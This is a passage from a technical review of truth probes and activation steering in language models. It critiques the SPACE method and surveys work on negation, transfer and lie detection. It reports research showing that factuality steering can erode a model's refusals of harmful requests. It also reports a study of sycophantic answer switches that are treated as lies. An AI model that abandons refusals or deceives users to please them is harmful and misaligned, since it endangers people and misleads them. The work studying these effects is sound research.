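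The most direct intervention is steering, in which a researcher changes a unit's activation while the model runs and checks whether the answers change. In the example, changing that number would never affect the answer. If raising it made the model answer "Canberra" more often, later layers would have to be using it in some way.

SPACE tries to improve the model's answers by steering the heads it selects, so its results are also a test of whether those heads affect the answers. Its last two stages build a direction for each selected head and add it to the model's activations.

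### How SPACE builds and adds its directions

The third stage begins with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without using labels. Wang and colleagues run it separately on the factuality and faithfulness embeddings. An embedding counts as positive if it lies where a factuality cluster overlaps a faithfulness cluster, and as negative otherwise. With $P$ for the positives and $N$ for the negatives, the target direction is the difference between their centroids (averages):

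$$d = \bar{f}_P - \bar{f}_N$$

The bars denote averages of the features $f(x)$ over each group.

It is unclear how anything gets into $P$. Each embedding comes from only one of the two datasets, so it can't belong to a cluster from each. Wang and colleagues would need a rule for when a TruthfulQA recording falls inside a cluster of PDTB recordings, and the preprint doesn't give one.

The printed definitions also don't include the labels "correct" and "hallucinated". In Inference-Time Intervention, the direction runs from the average false answer to the average true one, whereas here it runs from outside the overlap to inside it, which could contain hallucinated answers too. If short answers from both datasets formed a dense group, $d$ would point toward short answers. The direction would make sense if Wang and colleagues clustered only the correct answers and counted all hallucinated ones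 as negatives, but they do not mention doing so.

They then train the embeddings with a second contrastive loss. For each positive $x_i$, it is

$$\max\left(0,\; \lVert f(x_i) - d \rVert^2 - \max_j \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_j^-) \rVert^2 + m\right)$$

where the $x_j^-$ are negatives and $m$ is a margin. The stated aim is to concentrate on the "hardest" negative, the one closest to $x_i$. But the second maximum picks the one farthest away.

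Suppose a positive is at a squared distance of 1 from the target and 2 and 25 from two negatives, with a margin of 3. With the closest negative, the loss is 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so training keeps separating the positive from that negative. The inner maximum in the printed formula selects the farthest negative instead, which gives 1 − 25 + 3 = −21, and the outer maximum turns this into zero. Training on that example then stops even though one negative is still too close. Replacing the inner maximum with a minimum would fix this.

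The target is also odd, because $d$ is a difference between two positions and the loss uses it as a position. If the positives average 10 and the negatives average 8, then $d$ is 2, and the loss pulls the positives from 10 toward 2, past the negatives' average. The average positive would be a more sensible target, and it equals $d$ only when the negatives average zero.

The last stage, "dynamic space editing", adds a shift to the output of each layer:

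$$x^{l+1} = \mathrm{Norm}_2\left(x^{l+\frac{1}{2}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x^{l+\frac{1}{2}}) + \alpha \sum_{h} s_l^h\, \theta_l^h\right)$$

This is the shift used in Inference-Time Intervention, except that it is added at a different point in the model and uses $s_l^h$ in place of $\sigma$. Here $\theta_l^h$ is the direction for head $h$ in layer $l$. The shift is the same for every question, so "dynamic" is a misnomer.

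The printed sum also has the wrong size, because a head's direction has 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096. Li and colleagues add the shift before $W_O$, which converts it to the right size, but the SPACE formula leaves this step out. If the recordings were slices of the stream, each direction could go back into its own slice and the formula would work, but SPACE would then be editing slices rather than heads.

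### The benchmark results

The results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat are better than one would expect from these formulas, so the code may well differ from them. All figures are percentages.

| Method | True\*Info | Truthful | Informative | MC1 | PDTB overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.6 | 66.9 | 86.1 | 33.9 | 17.4 |
| Fine-tuned on TruthfulQA | 62.5 | 69.0 | 90.6 | 49.7 | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuned on PDTB | 46.1 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
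| Inference-Time Intervention | 59.9 | 68.9 | 87.0 | 33.9 | 14.8 |
| TruthX | 63.6 | 70.8 | 89.7 | 50.2 | 5.8 |
| SPACE | 67.1 | 71.2 | 94.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |

SPACE has the best score in every column, but more than half of its gain in True\*Info comes from more informative answers. True\*Info would have risen to 63.0% if only informativeness had improved, and to 61.3% if only truthfulness had. The share of truthful answers rose by 4.3 points, or about 28 of the roughly 654 test questions, and the table has no error bars.

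MC1 rose much more, by 19 points. Plain fine-tuning on TruthfulQA similarly raised MC1 by 16 points and truthful answers by only 2. MC1 depends on the probabilities a model assigns to the benchmark's reference answers, so a model can improve its score by learning what those answers tend to look like, with little change in what it writes itself.

The overall PDTB score is the product of three scores, which measure whether the model identifies relations that hold, resists counterfactual ones, and answers consistently. For the unmodified model, this is 79.3% × 27.1% × 81.2% = 17.4%. Most of SPACE's improvement comes from the counterfactual score, which rose to 35.5%. TruthX lowered the counterfactual score to 9.6%, which explains nearly all of the drop in its overall score.

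The comparison with fine-tuning gives SPACE an advantage, because SPACE trains on both datasets and each fine-tuned model trains on only one. Unsurprisingly, a model trained only on questions about popular myths gets worse at discourse relations. Wang and colleagues don't include the obvious competitor, a model fine-tuned on both datasets together.

The SPACE paper describes its reported scores as the best from published work, supplemented by its own experiments, so the rows may not share the same test conditions. It lists an MC1 of 50.2% for TruthX, but the TruthX paper reported 54.2% for the same model, which is higher than SPACE's 53.0%. A different split of the questions could explain the difference between the two TruthX scores.

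The True\*Info gains were at least as large on DeepSeek LLM 7B (12 points) and Qwen2-7B-Instruct (21 points). MC1 scores for three other models rose by only 0.5 to 1.6 points, compared with 13 to 19 points for the models in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### Training questions and judges

When a method is trained on 20% of TruthfulQA, the test questions are separate from the training questions but share their authors, kinds of misconception and answer style. A small sample seems to be enough to benefit from these similarities. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), head steering on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already beat the baseline with 20% of the data (496 samples).

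A test on other questions would be more informative. Li and colleagues applied their edit, unchanged, to multiple-choice versions of three other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google queries), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The SPACE preprint covers more models but tests them only on the two benchmarks used for training.

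Two LLaMA-2-7B models fine-tuned on human ratings of TruthfulQA answers judge whether SPACE's answers are truthful and informative. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) still uses judges of this kind. Such judges may reward the style of a good TruthfulQA answer, and an edit trained on the benchmark might teach the model that style. When Li and colleagues checked the older GPT-3 judges against human ratings, the judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but did not seem to favor any method. Wang and colleagues report no such check.

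Steering can also improve scores under a general-purpose judge. In *REAL*, GPT-5 mini rated the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after steering 48 heads. Truthful answers rose from 57.5% to 80.6%, and informative ones from 25.8% to 39.8%. The starting figure for informativeness is far below the 70.5% that Wang and colleagues' judges gave the closely related Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The models differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the judges, so True\*Info scores from different papers are hard to compare.

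### What a successful edit proves

SPACE's results show that its edits help on these benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence that the selected heads matter, because Wang and colleagues never steer randomly chosen heads. In one ablation, they replace the edit with a "negative" one, and performance collapses. If the negative edit reverses the direction, the collapse suggests that the sign matters, but a large enough edit in a bad direction could cause a similar collapse at almost any head.

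*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives a good example of the missing control. For each set of selected heads, it draws random sets of unselected heads with the same number in each layer. A second control also matches the heads' amount of attention to the image. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the study uses 250 sets for two of the comparisons, which lowers the minimum to 0.004.

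A selected set of heads may not be special even if it beats random heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch used the edit from Inference-Time Intervention and reproduced the advantage of probe-selected heads over random ones. To test whether a better edit would remove this advantage, they trained the edit directly to make true answers more probable and false ones less probable, instead of computing a shift from average activations.

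With trained edits, editing 16 random heads in Alpaca-7B often worked as well as editing the 16 selected ones, and both did about as well as training an edit across all the heads. The same random heads had done badly before. The researchers also tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these, each edited on its own, matched the edit across all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

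The trained edit has more freedom than "editing one head" suggests, however. In layer $l$, it adds

$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$, and $a$ and $b_h$ are trained. Only the sum is restricted to the chosen heads $S$. The strength $\langle a, o \rangle$ can depend on every head in the layer, so the edit could pick up a signal from an informative head and write it through a random one. The experiment is strong evidence that it doesn't much matter which head an edit writes through. It is weaker evidence about where the information used by the edit comes from.

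Steering can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how a direction that separates two classes can combine with another that changes the output. Suppose coordinate A is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate B is always zero in normal use, but raising it makes the model more cautious. A direction halfway between A and B separates the answers perfectly, and steering along it changes what the model writes. A researcher could easily conclude that the model uses A to decide what to say, even though all of the effect came from B.

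The difference between the average true and average false activations avoids this problem because B is zero in both averages, but a trained direction might not. A researcher can check by removing the signal as well as adding to it. Removing A would not change the answers, because the model never used it.

In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a truth probe's direction from the residual stream at layer 20 changed the model's behavior on 18.1% of statements. The study also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing 16 of its 16,384 features, chosen for both their alignment with the probe and their influence on the output, changed 12.1% of the responses. Removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe, regardless of their influence, changed 6.8%, and removing random features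 changed 0.7%.

Some truth probes find directions that affect a model's behavior. But this result concerns the residual stream, and a change in behavior is not necessarily an improvement.

Successful steering also doesn't require a readable signal. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming the color of an object. The vectors worked on most of the models, but no decoder in the study could recover the task's input-specific information from the residual stream. Small neural network probes seemed to succeed for this task, but a control task showed that they did just as well with random labels.

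### Four medical models that steering did not improve

Vankadaru and colleagues tested detection and control on the same models in July 2026. They used three 7-billion-parameter medical models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model gave about 21,000 answers to four sets of medical questions. For detection, they trained a logistic regression on the neurons of each layer and kept the best layer.

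The table gives AUROCs. The last column is the AUROC a detector would get if its only input were which set a question came from. It is calculated from the number of hallucinations in each question set.

| Model | Best probe | All neurons in the layer | 500 random neurons | Question set alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.77 |
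| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.67 |

A probe using randomly chosen neurons performs nearly as well as the best probe and better than one using the whole layer, where the extra neurons seem to add more noise than signal. Selecting neurons helps mainly in sets smaller than about 50.

The last column makes the detection results less impressive. The main AUROCs appear to pool all four question sets, which differ in difficulty. Meditron hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one set and 5% in another, so a probe can do well by recognizing the type of question. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested Meditron's detector within a single set, the AUROC was only 0.612 on MedMCQA and 0.582 on MedQA, the two sets of exam questions. Llama-3.1's detector scored 0.859 and 0.785 on the same two sets, so it must have relied on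 more than the question type.

For the steering tests, they found their targets on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. They tried three kinds of target:

- the neurons that contribute most to the layer's output
- the direction along which the activations vary most
- the difference between the average hallucinated and average correct activations

The controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a strength of zero.

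Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096 and barely includes zero. The selected neurons may have a slightly larger effect, but if these values are probabilities, even the interval's upper bound is less than one percentage point.

Stronger steering didn't help. Each additional unit of steering strength changed the log-odds of a correct answer by −0.0045, with an interval from −0.033 to 0.020. For a model that is right half the time, that change would lower accuracy from 50% to 49.9%.

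They also used McNemar's test to compare targeted steering with the controls for each of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The test counts only the questions where the two conditions give different results. If steering corrects 12 answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong, for example, the test compares 12 with 10. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 16 differences was significant.

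Some of these comparisons were unlikely to detect an effect. Llama-3.1 hallucinated on only 89 questions in the easiest set, which leaves about 18 in a 20% sample. The null result is more convincing on the exam questions, where the samples contain hundreds of errors.

The effect of the edits stayed flat as their strength increased, and Vankadaru and colleagues take this as evidence that the edits were not simply too weak. It could also mean that the test stopped before the edits became strong, since a strong enough push along almost any direction will eventually damage a model's answers. Testing an edit already known to change this kind of answer would have shown whether the setup could detect control over the answers at all.

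The choice of models also made success less likely. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA answered about 29% of the MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. If a model never learned which drug treats a disease, editing a few neurons won't supply the answer. Llama-3.1 is a better test because it answered 78% of the same questions correctly, but steering didn't reliably help it either.

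### Why a readable signal may not control the answer

Redundancy is one likely reason. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the residual stream when an answer is wrong, and later layers produce the error whenever the total is above 5. Each unit alone detects the error perfectly. Silencing one lowers the total only to 9, so the error still occurs, and a researcher would have to silence at least five to prevent it. The medical models are consistent with redundancy in one respect. Their best 50 neurons for detection were almost entirely different from one token position to the next, while the overall pattern of activity remained similar.

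The signal may also come after the mistake. If the wrong answer, Sydney, is already determined by layer 15 and the output of a head in layer 20 reflects low confidence, a probe on that head will detect the error. Changing the head's output might make the model add "I think", but the answer would still be Sydney. Changing a signal recorded before the answer starts can also fail to correct the answer if the signal tracks how obscure the question is.

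A direction that detects truth well can still be a poor choice for steering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared directions that separate true from false statements across many domains with directions specific to one domain. Steering along a domain-specific direction made Llama-3.3-70B more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction made performance slightly worse, although it was the better detector across domains.

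The effect may also depend on the kind of unit changed. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that edits to attention made two models more truthful, while edits to feed-forward blocks had much smaller effects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering heads reduced sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) more consistently than steering feed-forward activations did. The failure to control medical errors by changing neurons therefore doesn't imply that editing heads would fail.

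Edit strength is the easiest of these to vary, but the right value can be hard to find. In *Steering When Necessary*, stronger edits to more heads kept raising truthfulness on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat while making the answers less informative. SPACE's 8-point gain in informativeness on the same model is unusual by comparison.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger negative result in *Detection Without Correction*. They trained probes on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, then steered each model at one layer and one token, at six strengths. None of the hallucinated answers to 500 TriviaQA questions became correct in any of the 42 tests. They suggest that the probes found a correlate of hallucination rather than a cause, or that the edit was badly calibrated.

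A correction rate of exactly zero is hard to believe. Roy and colleagues report the same rate when the models sampled their answers at random, and sampling alone should correct a few wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong, and at least one of those answers was probably borderline. A fault in the steering or scoring code seems at least as likely an explanation as a general fact about language models, so the result adds little to the evidence from the medical models.

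### Factuality edits and refusals

An edit that makes a model more accurate can have side effects. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, tested Inference-Time Intervention and TruthX on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods raised the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA but also made it more likely to help with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

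A separate experiment varied the strength of a single direction trained to produce hallucinations. At the strongest setting, steering away from hallucination raised TruthfulQA accuracy from 14.4% to 26.1%, but the model also complied with most of the harmful requests, up from under 1%. A mild edit raised accuracy by about one percentage point and left nearly all refusals intact, so the loss of refusals depends heavily on the steering strength.

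Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between the heads involved in hallucination and those involved in refusal. To find the hallucination heads, they silence each head and compare how much the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fall. If silencing a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right answer's by 0.1, the head contributes 0.4 more to the wrong answer. They use the same kind of comparison to find refusal heads. Silencing 20 heads that ranked high for both hallucination and refusal greatly weakened the model's refusals.

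The side effect is well supported, since it appeared with three different edits, but the explanation is less certain. Silencing heads chosen partly for their role in refusal should weaken refusals whether or not those heads are involved in hallucination. Mahmoud and colleagues do not compare the 20 heads with refusal heads outside the overlap, or their steering direction with a random one of the same strength. Without these comparisons, they cannot rule out that safety training is simply easy to disrupt.

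Their result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination and harmful compliance have a common source. In the H-Neuron experiments, amplifying hallucination neurons made models more compliant, which suggests that suppressing hallucination should strengthen refusals. Mahmoud and colleagues saw refusals weaken instead. The two groups edited different parts of the model and used different questions, so running both edits on one model would show whether the results conflict.

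To preserve refusals, Mahmoud and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to refusal, then prevent fine-tuning from changing the model along those features. On commonsense tasks, this kept harmful compliance below 1%, with average accuracy about one point lower than with ordinary low-rank fine-tuning. They tested the method only during fine-tuning, so it may not protect refusals when an edit shifts activations directly, as SPACE does. Wang and colleagues report no tests of refusal, so it is unknown whether the edits behind SPACE's gains also weaken refusals.

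## Whether the signal is evidence of truthfulness

A head could outperform random heads at detection and change the model's answers when edited, yet still be unrelated to truthfulness. A model is truthful if it tends to give the answers it represents as true. A probe trained on answer pairs learns only to reproduce their labels, and in ordinary data several different properties fit the same labels.

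### Four readings of one score

Suppose a head's probe gives a high score to "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probe may be tracking any of these:

- the answer is correct
- the model represents the answer as true
- the model is confident, or recalls a lot about Australia
- the sentence is worded like those that people usually label true

The Canberra sentence has all four properties, so its score cannot separate them. Less ordinary cases can.

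| Case | Correct | Represented as true | Confident | Worded like a true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has absorbed the superstition answers that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model guesses an obscure chemist's birth year and happens to be right | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A model told to lie answers that Australia's capital is Sydney | No | No | Yes | Yes |
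| A model states that Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

(The last column depends on the training data. It assumes that blunt claims about luck usually have the label "false" and that the data contain few true sentences with "not".)

Better data can rule out some of these interpretations but probably not all of them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled. These sentences also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would do as well on such data as one that tracked truth. Adding disputed sentences would not help because nobody could label them reliably.

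### Directions that transfer between topics

The best evidence for a truth signal comes from probes that work on topics absent from their training data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used templates to write simple statements, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", and recorded the residual streams of three LLaMA-2 models at the period ending each statement.

They chose that token by experiment. They ran a model on the claim that Toronto is in Canada, copied its activations at one token and layer into a run on the claim that Chicago is in Canada, and measured how far the output moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Copying activations from the end of the statement had a large effect, so later layers evidently use something stored there.

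In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish-English translations. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so wording is unlikely to explain the result. Likelihood is also a poor explanation. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false, and among negated translations the correlation between probability and truth was −0.89. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of this kind.

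They then shifted activations along each probe's direction to make the model judge false statements true. With $PD$ for the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), they measured the effect as

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

Here $PD^+$ is the average for true statements, $PD^-$ the average for false ones, and $PD^-_{*}$ the average for false ones after the shift. If $PD^+$ is 0.6 and the shift raises the average for false statements from −0.6 to 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. On LLaMA-2-13B, the effect was 0.85 when the direction was the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, computed from statements about cities and their negations. The logistic regression direction from the same data had an effect of only 0.33, which fits the finding of Li and colleagues that probe weights make poor steering directions.

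But a direction computed from likely and unlikely text reached 0.70. The test statements were translations without "not", for which truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so this experiment can't separate a truth direction from a plausibility direction. The transfer results are better evidence.

Even transfer accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on the wording of the same statements, without any language model. Their accuracy is close to chance on most of the datasets, but a classifier trained on "larger than" has an accuracy of 0.00 on "smaller than". It presumably learns that sentences beginning with a large number are true, which is always wrong when the comparison is reversed.

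Marks and Tegmark's probe has an accuracy of 0.07 on this transfer with the 13B model, barely above the wording baseline. With the 70B model its accuracy is 0.55, which is close to chance but far above that baseline. In LLaMA-2-7B, the size used in the main SPACE experiments, the activations for these comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

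Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether probes still work when sentences are negated. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on other subjects were 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% accurate on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53 to 60%. They conclude that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

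Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They find that truth takes up two directions, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement is negated. In simplified form, an activation is

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Among affirmative statements, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$, so a probe trained only on these learns that sum. Among negated statements they differ along $t_G - t_P$. If the two directions are at right angles, the probe separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

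$$\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$$

If $t_G$ has length 2 and $t_P$ has length 1, the squared length of $t_G$ minus that of $t_P$ is 3, and the probe still works. If the lengths are equal, the difference is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_G$ has length 1 and $t_P$ has length 2, the difference is −3, so the probe labels true negations false and false ones true. One would expect an accuracy of 37% if $t_P$ were somewhat longer than $t_G$.

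The same formula may explain why the extra training data helped so little. Levinstein and Herrmann had about 16,000 affirmative statements, so the 550 negated ones were only about 3% of the total. If a probe's direction is the difference between the true and false averages, it still contains 93% of $t_P$ with this mix. Using equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would remove $t_P$. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on their two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more realistic lies.

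*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the relative strength of $t_G$ and $t_P$ in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changes from layer to layer. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ about 10%. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near zero on the negated versions. The two directions were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. In later layers $t_G$ dominated and the probes transferred well. The two-dimensional description therefore applies to one stage of the model's computation, not to all of it.

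Layer choice does not explain the failure on LLaMA 30B, because those probes used late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, its probes transferred well across simple logical changes and less well to question-answering benchmarks. The contrast between the 13B and 70B models on number comparisons is also consistent with the proposal. The negation failure is therefore good evidence against particular probes on particular models, but weak evidence that no model has a truth direction.

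### Recall and computation

A probe could classify simple factual statements correctly by detecting association between words instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark raise this possibility for models of intermediate size. For example, "Paris" and "France" are associated even in the false sentence "Paris is not in France." Testing the probe on negated statements can distinguish association from truth, as can testing it on claims that the model must work out instead of recall.

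Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.82, so the information was there. A probe trained on a two-city version, which a model can judge without counting, managed only 0.57 on the five-city version. That is roughly what one would expect from a probe that tracks recall. (The harder statements are also longer, which may account for some of the drop.)

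The recall reading doesn't easily explain another of their results. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, like "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. Arithmetic and geography share no associations, so the probe must have used something more general, perhaps whether the end of the statement matches the model's prediction.

The wording around a statement also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" in front of simple city statements, the probe directions were almost at right angles to those found without the question, although different instructions produced directions similar to each other. They also report that Haller and colleagues (2025) found truth probes to be fragile when they corrupted the wording of the statements themselves. SPACE puts an instruction in front of every answer pair, so a different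 instruction, or none, might change which heads it selects.

### How training could produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models may learn to mark statements as true or false, without being trained to do so, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A text that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

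They built a tiny model to test this. Each training text has a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, for example "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reading lowers the model's loss on the second attribute by

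$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho) \log_2 (1-\rho)$$

bits. The gain is one bit when half the texts are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The researchers still found a truth direction at 99%.

After reading "capital of France", the model adds a vector for Paris, the attribute it has memorized. After reading the attribute that actually follows, it subtracts that attribute's vector. The two vectors cancel if the text continues with Paris, but both remain if it continues with Rome, which makes the activation longer. The model does something similar with the subjects. The normalization step divides by the activation's length, so after a false statement the scores for the next attribute are smaller and the model is less confident. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, a linear probe at the attribute can't separate true and false texts in this model.

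During training, the model first memorized the facts and only later developed the truth direction. Such a direction could plausibly arise this way, but "truth" here means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most texts stated that smashing a mirror brings bad luck, the same mechanism would mark the superstition as true. The mechanism would therefore explain a probe that tracks what the model has learned to expect, including its misconceptions.

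The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a set of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of events had the label "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is certain-false even if the sentence is true, so the figures may only show that negations cluster.

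### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search only requires a probe to be consistent and confident about opposite statements, so it needs no human labels and isn't limited to questions with settled answers. Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA 30B with simple facts and their negations. The loss at the last layer was 0.009, which is nearly perfect, but accuracy was only 55.2%. Accuracy cannot fall below 50% in this test because the method doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true".

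The probe was detecting the word "not". It gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Subtracting each group's average was supposed to remove the information about which statements were negated, but it failed to do so for these sentences.

Even if the negation were hidden better, a low loss would not show that the probe tracks truth, because many other features also minimize the loss. Suppose half the questions are about Europe. A probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" on European questions, and the reverse on all others. Both terms of the loss would be zero. The average output would be 0.5 for both the "Yes" and the "No" texts, so subtracting the averages would not remove the pattern. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods find whatever feature is most prominent, which may not be the model's knowledge.

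Stricter tests of logic do not isolate truth either. For any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \land P) + \Pr(\lnot x \lor \lnot P) = 1$$

so a probe could track "true and commonly believed" and still assign probabilities that add up correctly. SPACE uses labels, which rules out the Europe feature as long as it is unrelated to correctness. Labels do nothing about properties that go along with correctness throughout the data.

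### One truth direction or many

If heads or layers carried a general truth signal, a probe trained on one task should work on others. Orgad and colleagues found that error probes mostly fail this test. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to seven sets of questions. Probes transferred well among sets that mainly require recalling facts, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but poorly between those and sets on biology or mathematics. Training a probe on six sets together did not prevent large drops in performance on the seventh.

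The word "orthogonal" in the title of Azizian and colleagues' paper is too strong. They apply it to pairs of probes with a cosine similarity below 0.5, but two random directions in 3,584 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.03 of zero. A similarity of 0.3 would therefore count as orthogonal despite being a large overlap. They also found that L1 probes for different tasks use almost separate sets of coordinates, but this adds little support because an L1 penalty picks arbitrarily among correlated coordinates.

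Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure of similarity between probes. Most coordinates hardly vary in real activations, so two probes can differ greatly in weights that have little effect on their scores. For example, if two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, the ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests opposite probes. The variance-weighted cosine is 0.998, and the probes classify nearly every text alike. In their tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the weighted one explained 98%.

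The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained for that data and is almost perfect, any probe whose scores correlate with it must also do well.

They also argue that failed transfer doesn't rule out a general direction, since training on one domain may not find it. A probe trained on all their domains at once did well on all of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of that paper, probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets gave reliable transfer.

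However, success on every training domain is weak evidence of a shared direction. If each task had its own unrelated direction, the sum of those directions would work on every task. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their seven separate probes did about as well as one probe trained on all seven sets, and Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be combinations of this kind. Tests on tasks left out of training are more informative, but the results with six training sets conflict with those with more than 40. The difference may come from the number of training sets or from how similar they are to the test sets.

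### Lies and misleading truths

Deliberate falsehoods are the natural way to separate what a model represents as true from what it writes. Ying and colleagues collected some by asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asking them again with a made-up biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

Probes trained on five other kinds of truth, from definitions to facts about fictional worlds, transferred well among those kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these switches. Post-training seems to be partly responsible, since similar probes reached 0.74 on the base model and 0.62 on the chat version.

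Some switched answers are honest, though. A claimed expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that was unsure of its first answer could reasonably change its estimate. A probe that tracked what the model now represents as true would then correctly classify the new answer as honest. Testing only questions the model was almost certain about at first would remove many of these cases.

In another test, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person. The user therefore expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies. A probe that detects literal truth should have an AUROC near zero on this test, and one that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should have an AUROC near one. The probes trained on ordinary statements again scored fairly close to 0.5, so neither description fits them well.

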